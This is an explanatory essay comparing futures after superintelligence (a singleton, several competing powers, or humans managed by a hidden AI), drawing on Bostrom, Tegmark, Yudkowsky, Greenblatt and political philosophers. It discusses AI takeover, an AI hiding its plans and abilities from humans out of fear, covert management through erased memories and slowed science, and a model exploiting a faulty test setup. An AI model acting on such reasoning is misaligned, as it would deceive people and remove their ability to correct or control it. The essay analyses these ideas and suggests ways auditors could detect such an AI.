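# After superintelligence: one ruling power, many powers, or humanity under hidden management

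## What are the three futures, and how do they differ?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every important field, including science, persuasion and military planning. People who expect such systems disagree about what would follow. In one possible future, a single power ends up above all others, an outcome that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). In a second, multipolar future, there are several powers at the top, and none can overrule all the rest. In a third, humans survive under a superintelligence that keeps them, steers them and perhaps hides its existence from them.

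### Superintelligence, alignment and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition concerns only ability, so a human mind running on a computer could qualify, as could a program written from scratch, whether or not either has experiences. The Oxford Martin School's page on the book compares humans with gorillas, because the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and human fate would come to depend on the machine in the same way.

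Whether that dependence is bad is largely a matter of alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects would want it to pursue. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes Prometheus, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Prometheus causes trouble for some people because it is very competent and does not fully share their goals. It need not be malicious or conscious to do so. Alignment comes in degrees and varies with whose goals are considered. For example, a system that faithfully served a dictator would be badly misaligned with his subjects.

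A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination can be much harder than destruction. In a 2014 comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb, because it could have struck Soviet cities, rebuilt its small stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its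 territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If Lumifer is right, the United States could have caused enormous destruction but still lacked a decisive strategic advantage.

The holder of such an advantage could create a singleton, mainly by stopping everyone else from catching up. A singleton could also form without conquest, as some of Bostrom's examples show.

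### The singleton

Bostrom uses "singleton", a set-theory term for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain need not be the whole universe, because singletons too far apart to affect one another could exist at the same time. But a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach.

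A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, or an upload (a human mind copied onto a computer) that enhanced itself to superintelligence and then took over the world. Bostrom's remaining examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency.

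He also imagines a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to favor one another. While followers are few, outsiders lose little by ignoring it. Once there are enough followers, and they can monitor who complies, outsiders do better by joining. Each new member makes staying out a little worse, until everyone has joined. If the code also prescribes enough for world society to coordinate towards goals, that society is a singleton, even though nobody gives orders to everybody else.

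According to Bostrom, these very different orders share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party's best separate choice leaves all of them worse off than an available agreement would. An arms race is the usual example. World government is only one type of singleton, and he warns against assuming that the others would have the rigidity and micromanagement that people associate with large bureaucracies. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

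The time messages take to travel gives some reason to expect local independence even under a ruling machine. Tegmark puts the round trip of a message across the Earth at about 0.1 second, roughly the timescale of human thought. A small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second gets through a hundred million operations in that time. If each operation is to the AI what a tenth of a second is to a person, the wait is equivalent to ten million seconds, or about four months. A planetary ruler that insisted on approving every local decision would impose that delay each time.

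How much a singleton must control is less settled than the definition suggests. In the comments under KatjaGrace's post, diegocaleiro proposed that the ability to halt evolutionary pressures would be enough, even if the singleton could do nothing else. Paul Christiano replied that he was not sure what such a limited singleton would mean. Bostrom requires effective control over matters such as taxation and territory, which counts against diegocaleiro's proposal. A comment by Sebastian_Hagen is more helpful because it separates having ultimate power from using it. A singleton might hold all of that power and interfere very little. Bostrom allows for a machine singleton of this kind, which could enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be "virtually undetectable" to its inhabitants from day to day.

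### The multipolar world

In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Arnold and Dakara define the opposite case, a multipolar future, as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition is broad enough to include the present. Tegmark describes today's world as multipolar, with competing nations and multinational corporations at the top level. He also points out that collaboration and competition occur at every level below, from states to companies to people to the cells of a body. Only powers at the top level count, so a country with fifty provinces is still one power.

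Multipolar worlds with superintelligence differ from one another most in how many AIs hold the most power. If there are four of similar strength, each can watch the other three, bargain with them individually, and join an alliance against any that pulls ahead, so peace or war may depend on a few decisions. Their situation would resemble that of the great powers in nineteenth-century Europe.

If there are billions of AIs, copying themselves as easily as people copy files, no single AI's decision counts for much. Prices, laws and selection shape the outcome, and the kinds of AI that earn most or reproduce fastest become the most common, whether or not anyone wanted that. Economics and evolutionary biology suit this world better than game theory, which suits the world of four. *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson that Tegmark cites, is the best-known attempt to describe such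 a population in detail, in this case one made up of uploads.

Even with billions of AIs, a world is a singleton rather than multipolar if one government, or one sufficiently demanding code, binds them all.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* presents the widest range of futures in this literature, with twelve "aftermath scenarios". He chose them to span the possibilities but does not claim that the list is exhaustive. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condensed each into a line or two for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The right-hand column below marks the scenarios that bear on the choice between one power, many powers and management by a superintelligence.

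| Scenario | What happens | Relevant here? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live side by side under property rights | Yes: many powers |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes: one power, open management |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and live on a guaranteed income | No: nobody has built a superintelligence |
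| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone building another | Yes: one power, little management |
| Protector god | An AI promotes human happiness and hides so well that many doubt it exists | Yes: hidden management |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology it produces | Yes: human control |
| Conquerors | AI takes over and gets rid of humanity | No: no humans remain |
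| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy heirs | No: no humans remain |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Yes: one power, open management |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research | Partly: one power, no superintelligence |
| Reversion | Humanity goes back to a pre-technological society | No: no superintelligence |
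| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means first | No: no superintelligence |

The comparison excludes the "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios because they leave no humans to govern. One of the three futures could still end in either scenario.

### How many powers, and who sets the limits?

Tegmark opens his chapter with seven questions about what the reader wants. One is whether humans or machines should be in control. In his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), an online questionnaire that accompanied the book, he also asks who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. None of the seven questions is about how many powers there should be, although the scenarios differ on this.

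A world with a hidden overlord can also be a singleton or multipolar, because the terms describe different things. "Singleton" and "multipolar" describe how many powers are at the top, while "hidden overlord" describes who sets the limits of human life and whether humans know it. A hidden overlord is a superintelligence that steers human affairs while concealing that it does so. This is the secret form of zoo-like management, which covers any arrangement, open or hidden, in which a superintelligence keeps humans alive and sets the limits of their lives.

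| | Humans set the limits | Machines set them, and humans know | Machines set them, and humans do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One top-level power** | Democratic world republic; 1984; enslaved god | Benevolent dictator; zookeeper | Protector god |
| **Several top-level powers** | Today's world; rival human groups, each in control of a superintelligence | Libertarian utopia; several AIs that keep humans by treaty | Several AIs that all agree to hide |

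One way to place a world in a column is to ask who would get their way if humans and machines disagreed about something that mattered to both. Humans can approve of how they are ruled without being in charge. Most people like the rules under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, but those who would prefer more say over their society keep quiet because they know that challenging the machine would be suicidal. The libertarian utopia belongs in the middle column for a similar reason. Humans there own land and ban advanced machines from their own zones, but nobody can challenge the superintelligences, and human property survives because the AIs have agreed among themselves to protect it.

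A forecast of how many powers there will be therefore leaves open who will rule and whether people will know it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Even if he is right, that singleton could be a world republic, a machine tyranny or a hidden guardian.

A hidden overlord will usually be a singleton, because a superintelligence that hides from humans has to prevent everyone else from exposing it. A rival of equal strength could expose it at any moment, for gain or by accident. It also has to stop humans from building a second superintelligence capable of detecting it. A singleton can, by definition, suppress such threats. The exception is a group of AIs that all want secrecy and have nothing to gain by breaking it. An AI that secretly manipulated one government among many would be hidden but would not be an overlord.

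Open management doesn't require such a monopoly. Several states jointly manage Antarctica by treaty, and several superintelligences could keep a human reserve on similar terms, each for its own reasons and each checking that the others kept to the agreement. Whether they remained separate powers would depend on how much the agreement covered. Bostrom's self-enforcing code produces a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate all of world society. An agreement only about humans would probably not do that, nor would a rule as limited as the protection of private property in the libertarian utopia.

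The other corner of the table combines a singleton with human rule, and it can be a democracy. Bostrom says the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals and actions. A world republic that controlled every superintelligence, and that no one inside or outside could overthrow, would have both of the powers in his definition. Tegmark's "enslaved god" belongs in the same cell but is much less reassuring. He notes that whoever controls the confined machine could use it to build a world free of disease and poverty, or a brutally repressive one in which the controllers live as gods. "Humans set the limits" can therefore describe rule by everybody or by one man.

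The gatekeeper does not fit any single cell. It has supreme power but uses it only to block rival superintelligences. Humans run everything else and could even cause their own extinction. People who know the gatekeeper exists might still never notice it intervening, since it could distract researchers or erase their memories of a promising result. How far humans are in charge depends on how much they want another superintelligence. If settling other stars turned out to require one, the gatekeeper would keep them in the Solar System for good.

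## How could a superintelligence manage humans without being seen, and why would it?

The gatekeeper works quietly because its builders told it to disturb human life as little as possible. The protector god in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* has a much broader goal. It tries to make human life go well while letting people feel that they run their own affairs.

### The protector god

Tegmark gives this AI practically unlimited knowledge and power. It watches everything people do and acts through many small interventions that nobody recognises as such. In the 1930s it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could stop an accidental nuclear war through an event that everyone would attribute to luck. It could also speed up invention by giving people ideas for useful technologies in their sleep.

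To stay hidden, the AI needs technology far ahead of anything humans have. Tegmark takes his example from the film *Transcendence*, in which tiny machines have spread almost everywhere and become part of the natural world. The AI also has to keep its lead, so it may slow human science to stop people from building instruments that could expose it. As a result, people get much less technology than a benevolent dictator would give them. They can use only what they can understand and reinvent for themselves, with an occasional hint from the AI.

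To stay hidden, an AI would also have to let people suffer, because it would soon reveal itself if it prevented every plane crash and cured every sick child. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers at Bletchley Park know in advance about German submarine attacks. They act on only a fraction of them so that Germany won't guess that they have broken its codes.

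Tegmark suggests that a protector god could emerge if the makers of Prometheus, his fictional AI, handed control to it, and it later hid and erased people's knowledge of it. It would hide because it wants people to have meaning as well as comfort. The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs from food and safety at the bottom to meaning and purpose at the top. A benevolent dictator can meet the lower needs openly, but its subjects know that the machine has already made every discovery they could hope to make, and many of them find their lives pleasant but pointless. The protector god hides to spare people that knowledge.

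Bostrom's "virtually undetectable" singleton is a milder case, because he does not say that it conceals its existence. People might know about it as they know about the central bank, and go months without thinking about it. He adds that it might deliberately increase the diversity of the society inside it if that served its goals, using evolutionary algorithms among other means, and nobody would experience that as an order.

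Isaac Asimov imagined a third kind of secrecy in his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four giant computers, the Machines, plan the world economy, and people follow their advice because it has ended war and famine. Then a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain produces too little. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds that people connected with the failures belong to a society that opposes the Machines, and he suspects sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines are arranging these minor failures themselves so that their opponents lose influence. The Machines must protect humanity from harm, and she believes humanity would come to harm without them. She thinks they won't explain themselves because the truth might make people unhappy.

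Everyone in the story knows that the Machines exist and what their official job is. The Machines hide only how much they decide. They can do this without invisible devices or erased memories, so an AI far weaker than the protector god could do the same. Officials would keep signing decisions they believed were their own.

### The zookeeper

Tegmark's zookeeper AI is as powerful as the protector god, but its captives know that it keeps them, and they sometimes lament their fate. The AI may want a breeding population of humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Zoos put visitors' happiness before that of the pandas, so Tegmark expects the AI to provide food, safety and just enough variety to make its humans interesting to watch.

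He also describes a zoo that starts with good intentions. The builders of a friendly AI instruct it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself, but they forget to ask for freedom. The AI confines the humans to a "happiness factory", where it feeds them, keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and drugs. It uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

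### Why keep humans at all?

An AI that cares about people or finds them interesting can keep them even if they are of no use to it. Usefulness is a weaker reason because it is probably temporary. An AI that has just taken power may need people to run power stations and chip factories until it has enough robots. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that killing fewer people might help the AI keep human allies for a while. Neither reason would protect anyone once robots could do all the work.

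Trade might seem a longer-lasting reason for a superintelligence to keep humans. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country gains from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns. Sylvania needs ten hours for each batch. If each country makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

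The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. Freedonia might gain more by taking the land, as Europeans often did in the Americas. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and owners sent many of them to the glue factory. Yudkowsky thinks humans would be in the same position, because a superintelligence could use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wants than humans could.

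The AI might also keep humans alive in exchange for something from another party. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI meets later, who might care about humans and offer it something to spare them. He also mentions acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. But the AI may not yet be able to predict well enough for such a bargain during the takeover, when sparing people would hinder it most.

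The AI might also worry about its reputation. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, avturchin asked whether the billionaire Bernard Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. An AI that killed the species that created it could look like a dangerous partner to any superintelligence it met later. It might need millions of years to be sure that no others exist, and the matter in human bodies would be worth less to it as it spread through space.

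Boris Kashirin replied that humans would be more like rocks to such an AI, since they cannot negotiate, and that nobody loses trust in someone for breaking a rock. Other AIs would learn little about how they would fare from seeing an AI exploit a creature that cooperates whatever happens to it. But faul_sname pointed out that an AI would still be wary if it feared others might see it as equally exploitable. The motive seems real to me only for an AI that expects to meet its equals and isn't sure it would be stronger.

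### The price of a little sunlight

A superintelligence would have to give up very little of the Sun's energy to keep the Earth habitable. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At the Earth's distance d, that light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The Earth therefore receives a fraction R²/4d² of the Sun's output. With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, that fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight and lose roughly one part in two billion of the energy it would otherwise collect.

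Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. If an AI did want humans to live, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

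His argument also needs at least one superintelligence that would try to capture all the sunlight. He expects companies to build such systems because persistence makes an AI good at hard problems. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model in 2024. The model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. He argues that an AI content with a small solar panel would fail commercially, and its makers would build another.

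Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another thought a fairer comparison would be a man who takes over your small company and makes a fortune from it, and whom you then ask for the $77 a year you used to earn. People find that request much harder to refuse. Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about charity. He argues that wealth doesn't make Arnault spend money on goals he doesn't have, and he doesn't deny that Arnault does good.

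He is right on that narrow point, and his main critics accept it. They dispute how likely it is that an AI would have no wish at all to spare humans. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a very weak wish to spare humans could outweigh so small a gain. Christiano cites humans as evidence that such wishes occur, since people devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures, although evolution had no such goal. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their trainers reward them for behaving kindly.

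Greenblatt thinks the main effect of keeping humans alive would be to delay the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be in a hurry, be locked in a race with other AIs, or never act on the motive. After including deaths in the takeover itself and AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates that half of all living people would die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

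A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans may still use none of its resources to keep them alive. If the AI can reach billions of galaxies, a billionth of its resources may be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers a living Earth may still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it likes best. Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a tiny fraction of its resources however large they turn out to be. He thinks humans often care in this way, and suggests that few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter doubted that training would make an AI care in this way too. Nobody has evidence that would settle this question, and much of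 the disagreement about whether humans would survive depends on it.

An AI's small motives could also include bad ones. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak would not have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over them. He said he might prefer death to the result. Christiano answered that he was disputing only the claim that AIs would care too little to bother keeping humans, and that he had set spite aside.

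The hole in the Dyson sphere may also be the wrong measure of what an AI would give up to keep the Earth lit. *On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun as a store of mass-energy for building computers. An AI that wanted to dismantle the Sun would lose nearly all of that store if it had to leave the Sun shining for the Earth's sake, but it could light the Earth with lamps instead. The light that falls on the Earth in a billion years carries about as much energy as 6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of matter (by E = mc²), which is about three parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's mass. Even if the AI converted matter to light very wastefully, it would give up less by using lamps than by leaving a hole in the sphere, but everyone on Earth would know that something had happened to the Sun.

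### Why hide?

An AI that uses few resources to spare humans will usually be visible. Greenblatt notes that a very weak motive might lead it to boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or to scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. People in the shelter would know where they were. Even if the AI built a shell around the Sun and left a hole just large enough to light the Earth, the Moon would be dark for most of every month. A round hole wide enough to light the Moon's whole orbit would give up about 3,600 times as much sunlight, and infrared telescopes would still pick up the shell's waste heat.

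To hide completely, the AI would have to leave the Sun alone or fake the sky. Leaving the Sun alone means giving up about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives. An AI with a whole galaxy of about a hundred billion stars might accept that loss, but it would also have to avoid dimming too many of the stars that human astronomers watch. An AI with only a slight wish to keep humans is therefore more likely to act as a zookeeper. It would need some further reason to stay hidden like the protector god.

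The protector god hides because people are happier when they believe they are in control. A superintelligence might also hide to study people. In a list of explanations for the absence of aliens, the astronomer Frank Drake compares hidden aliens to naturalists who study wildlife from blinds, shelters that keep animals from noticing them. People would behave differently if they knew a superintelligence was watching, so an AI that wanted to study ordinary human life would have reason to stay hidden.

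A weaker AI might hide out of fear. If humans could still switch it off, bomb its data centres or build a competitor, it would have good reason to conceal its plans and abilities. This motive fades as the AI grows more powerful, because secrecy doesn't make it any safer once nobody can threaten it. An AI that had hidden only out of fear would then probably reveal itself if secrecy hindered it in any way. For hidden rule to last for centuries, the AI would need a motive like the protector god's or the naturalist's, or an instruction from its builders that it still followed.

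### Could the managed find out?

In Asimov's story, Byerley and Calvin have the same facts, but he thinks the Machines' opponents are causing the failures, while she thinks the Machines are causing the failures in order to get rid of those opponents. Any human who tried to expose a hidden overlord would face the same difficulty, since every trace of it would also have an ordinary explanation.

Astronomers have long argued over a similar problem, the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is common in the galaxy, it is puzzling that we see no sign of it. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), John Ball proposed that extraterrestrial civilisations may have set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. He also predicted that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found" (quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015). Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* had already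 suggested in 1937 that intelligent races might watch younger civilisations without interfering, according to Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024).

That prediction makes the hypothesis very hard to test. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. The probability of seeing nothing is 1 whether the aliens hide perfectly or don't exist, so the ratio is 1, and another century of silence would not change the odds between a perfect zoo and an empty galaxy. Likewise, the absence of a perfectly hidden protector god from every photograph and computer log is no evidence for or against it, so anyone who believes in it must have some other reason.

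Imperfect hiding is easier to test. One confirmed alien probe would refute the claim that the rest of the galaxy is empty, and one machine of unknown origin in the soil would come close to refuting the claim that humans are alone with their own technology. Evidence about a hypothesis's assumptions also counts. Ball's zoo hypothesis requires many civilisations that all follow a rule against contact, because a single violation would end the silence. If biologists learned that life almost never begins, the hypothesis would become less likely even if nobody had searched for these civilisations. Drake rejects a related explanation, an ethical rule against interfering with other civilisations, partly because human history shows no sign of such a rule.

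A long run without nuclear war could also be evidence of a hidden guardian. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that the risk of accidental nuclear war is as low as one in a thousand per year. Even at that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years would be about 0.005%. If humanity kept its missiles on alert and still avoided one for that long, the odds in favour of a guardian that always prevents nuclear war would rise about 22,000-fold. The eight decades since 1945 are much weaker evidence. An unprotected world would have a 92% chance of getting through them at a risk of one in a thousand per year, and a 45% chance at one in a hundred. The odds of a guardian therefore rise by factors of 1.1 and 2.2 respectively, which is very little for a hypothesis that starts out so improbable.

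A long peace would also suggest that the risk had been lower than people thought. To tell a guardian from a safer world, investigators would need to estimate the risk from evidence other than the record of wars, such as the failure rates of warning systems. A guardian that had been at work throughout would already have changed that record. If it started work on a known date, investigators could compare the years before and after, though it could spoil the comparison by allowing some disasters, as the codebreakers did. It would presumably still prevent the worst ones, so investigators might check whether large disasters are rarer than the number of small ones would suggest.

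People looking for a hidden superintelligence would have an advantage over astronomers looking for Ball's aliens, because a superintelligence built on Earth has makers and is for some time too weak to hide from them. Somebody buys the chips, pays for the electricity and reads the test results. An auditor could compare the computing power a company bought with the work its known systems did, and so notice an undeclared system or a declared one that was doing more than its operators believed. If the AI later gained Prometheus's ability to erase memories and alter files, clean records would no longer show that it wasn't there. Paper copies held by people who did not know what they had might still be worth checking.

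## Would life under a benevolent manager be a good life?

A manager that nobody ever detects might still do people a great deal of good. This section assumes that the superintelligence is competent, wants human lives to go well and will never change its mind, so that we can judge the arrangement rather than the machine. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1970 that we might never get control back from computers once they had it, and that they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. It also quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who welcomed the idea in 2015 and said that he wanted "to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Others think a pet's life would be bad for a human however well the owner behaved.

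### Can a kind master leave people free?

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that being free means having no master. He says one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if the person affected has no control over it, so even kind interference can be arbitrary. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

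Luck sets out what this implies for AI before he answers it. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us even if it never interfered in our choices, because it could interfere and we could not control it. We should therefore not want one to exist. Even if it asked people what they wanted before it acted, they could not overthrow it if it stopped listening, as citizens can overthrow a government.

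Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" for domination, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. An open manager fails this test. Under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, for example, the people who want more say keep quiet. A hidden manager dominates people just as much, but it would seem to pass because nobody fears or flatters a ruler they have never heard of.

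Luck replies by putting God in place of the superintelligence. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overrule him. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI should therefore hope that no such God exists. This conclusion will trouble people who would welcome God, but others can accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God.

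Luck's second argument doesn't depend on religion. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. Humans go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life unless their AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. The future in which the AI stops them is plainly better, even though it contains more domination of humans. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something is still able to stop us for the right reasons. An essay from the University of Cambridge makes the related point that moral progress has already taken away people's freedom to keep slaves and to put children to work in factories.

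The example of the aliens is a good reason to want some check on human majorities, but a weaker reason to want one that nobody can contest. Legislatures abolished slavery, and voters can remove legislators. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call the idea of being "rightly dominated" by an AI highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and more so if we don't. People under a hidden manager would be in an even worse position, because they could not even ask whether it was interfering for the right reasons. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

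Pettit's own work offers a better argument for the manager. He wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends, because people with power over others are so hard to keep honest. Much of the domination today is private. A manager that reliably stopped violent husbands, bullying employers and corrupt police would free their victims from masters who actually interfere. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so a woman who escaped a violent husband might be freer overall, despite having a new and much more powerful master.

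### A mother's care

Luck also compares the manager to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom he cites, argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing that power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a similar comparison at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. He thinks companies will fail to keep superintelligent machines submissive, because the machines will find ways around any restraint, so he proposed giving them something like maternal instincts. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects that most such machines would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want us to die. He said he did not know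 how to build such an instinct.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, said Hinton's proposal framed the problem the wrong way and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to aim for a cooperative relationship between people and AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, was more sympathetic, but he wanted engineers to hardwire the machines so that they could only pursue goals people gave them, within fixed guardrails. This would keep the machines as servants, an arrangement close to the one Hinton thinks cannot last.

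Maternal instinct is also more conditional than Hinton's comparison suggests. Sarah Hrdy's *Mother Nature* (1999) describes how mothers in many species, including humans, have abandoned newborns when times were hard. But even if Hinton's proposal worked and the machines cared for us unconditionally, we would be in the position of a baby, whose cry gets results only because the mother cares and who controls nothing in Pettit's sense. Human mothers, however, answer to relatives and courts, and more importantly, their children grow up. Luck accepts that the case for dominating children rests partly on their immaturity and does not carry over to adults. People in the care of a superintelligence would never outgrow it, unless it set out to make them its equals. Hinton may be right about how to secure survival, which is his concern, without having described a life that an adult should want.

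### Contact with the real world

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the usual test of whether freedom matters less when life is pleasant enough. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences two years at a time, coming out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next set. While inside, you think it is all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He inferred that they want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that they want contact with a reality that is not man-made.

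The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether the refusals came from attachment to the life people already have. In experiments published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did. His samples were small, but the results suggest that this attachment explains part of the reaction to Nozick's case. They don't show that people are indifferent to reality, since about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives still wanted to leave a life they had no complaint about.

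Tegmark's "happiness factory", with its virtual reality and drugs, is nearly an experience machine. Life under his protector god is much less like one. People there have real friends and children, and the bridges they build carry traffic. But they are wrong about why things go well. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. If a protector god had sent the daydream, Kekulé would have been wrong about whose idea it was, though he would still have had to see what it meant and persuade other chemists.

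Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which is closer to this case. It produces in the world whatever result you would have produced, and he thought such machines disturb us because they live our lives for us. An open manager might also do most of the work, but its subjects would know which achievements were their own. A chess player today knows that a computer could have found a better move, but if the computer secretly weakened her opponents, she would not know whether she was good at chess.

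### Consent to a secret

Nobody can agree to an arrangement without knowing about it. A defender of the hidden manager might answer that people would agree if asked, and that a superintelligence could predict their answers. But the manager would then be deciding on its own evidence that it was entitled to rule, and nobody could check the prediction. A more promising answer is that people might agree beforehand. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and a founding generation could likewise vote to have a protector god and to forget the vote. But patients can leave the trial, an ethics committee supervises it, and it ends after a few months. The founders' grandchildren would live under the manager without having voted for it, and they could not find out that a vote had taken place.

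An open manager also has a weak claim to people's consent. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume ridiculed the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Still, people under an open manager, like the man on the ship, know that someone is in charge, so they can complain and ask about its plans.

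The larger loss under a hidden manager is people's ability to correct it. Even a very competent manager could be mistaken about what people value, and values change. The protector god sees every thought, but none of them is an opinion about being managed, because nobody believes they are. When its choices go wrong, people blame the government or bad luck, so they don't try to change the manager. They feel that they govern themselves, but they have no way to refuse the manager's decisions.

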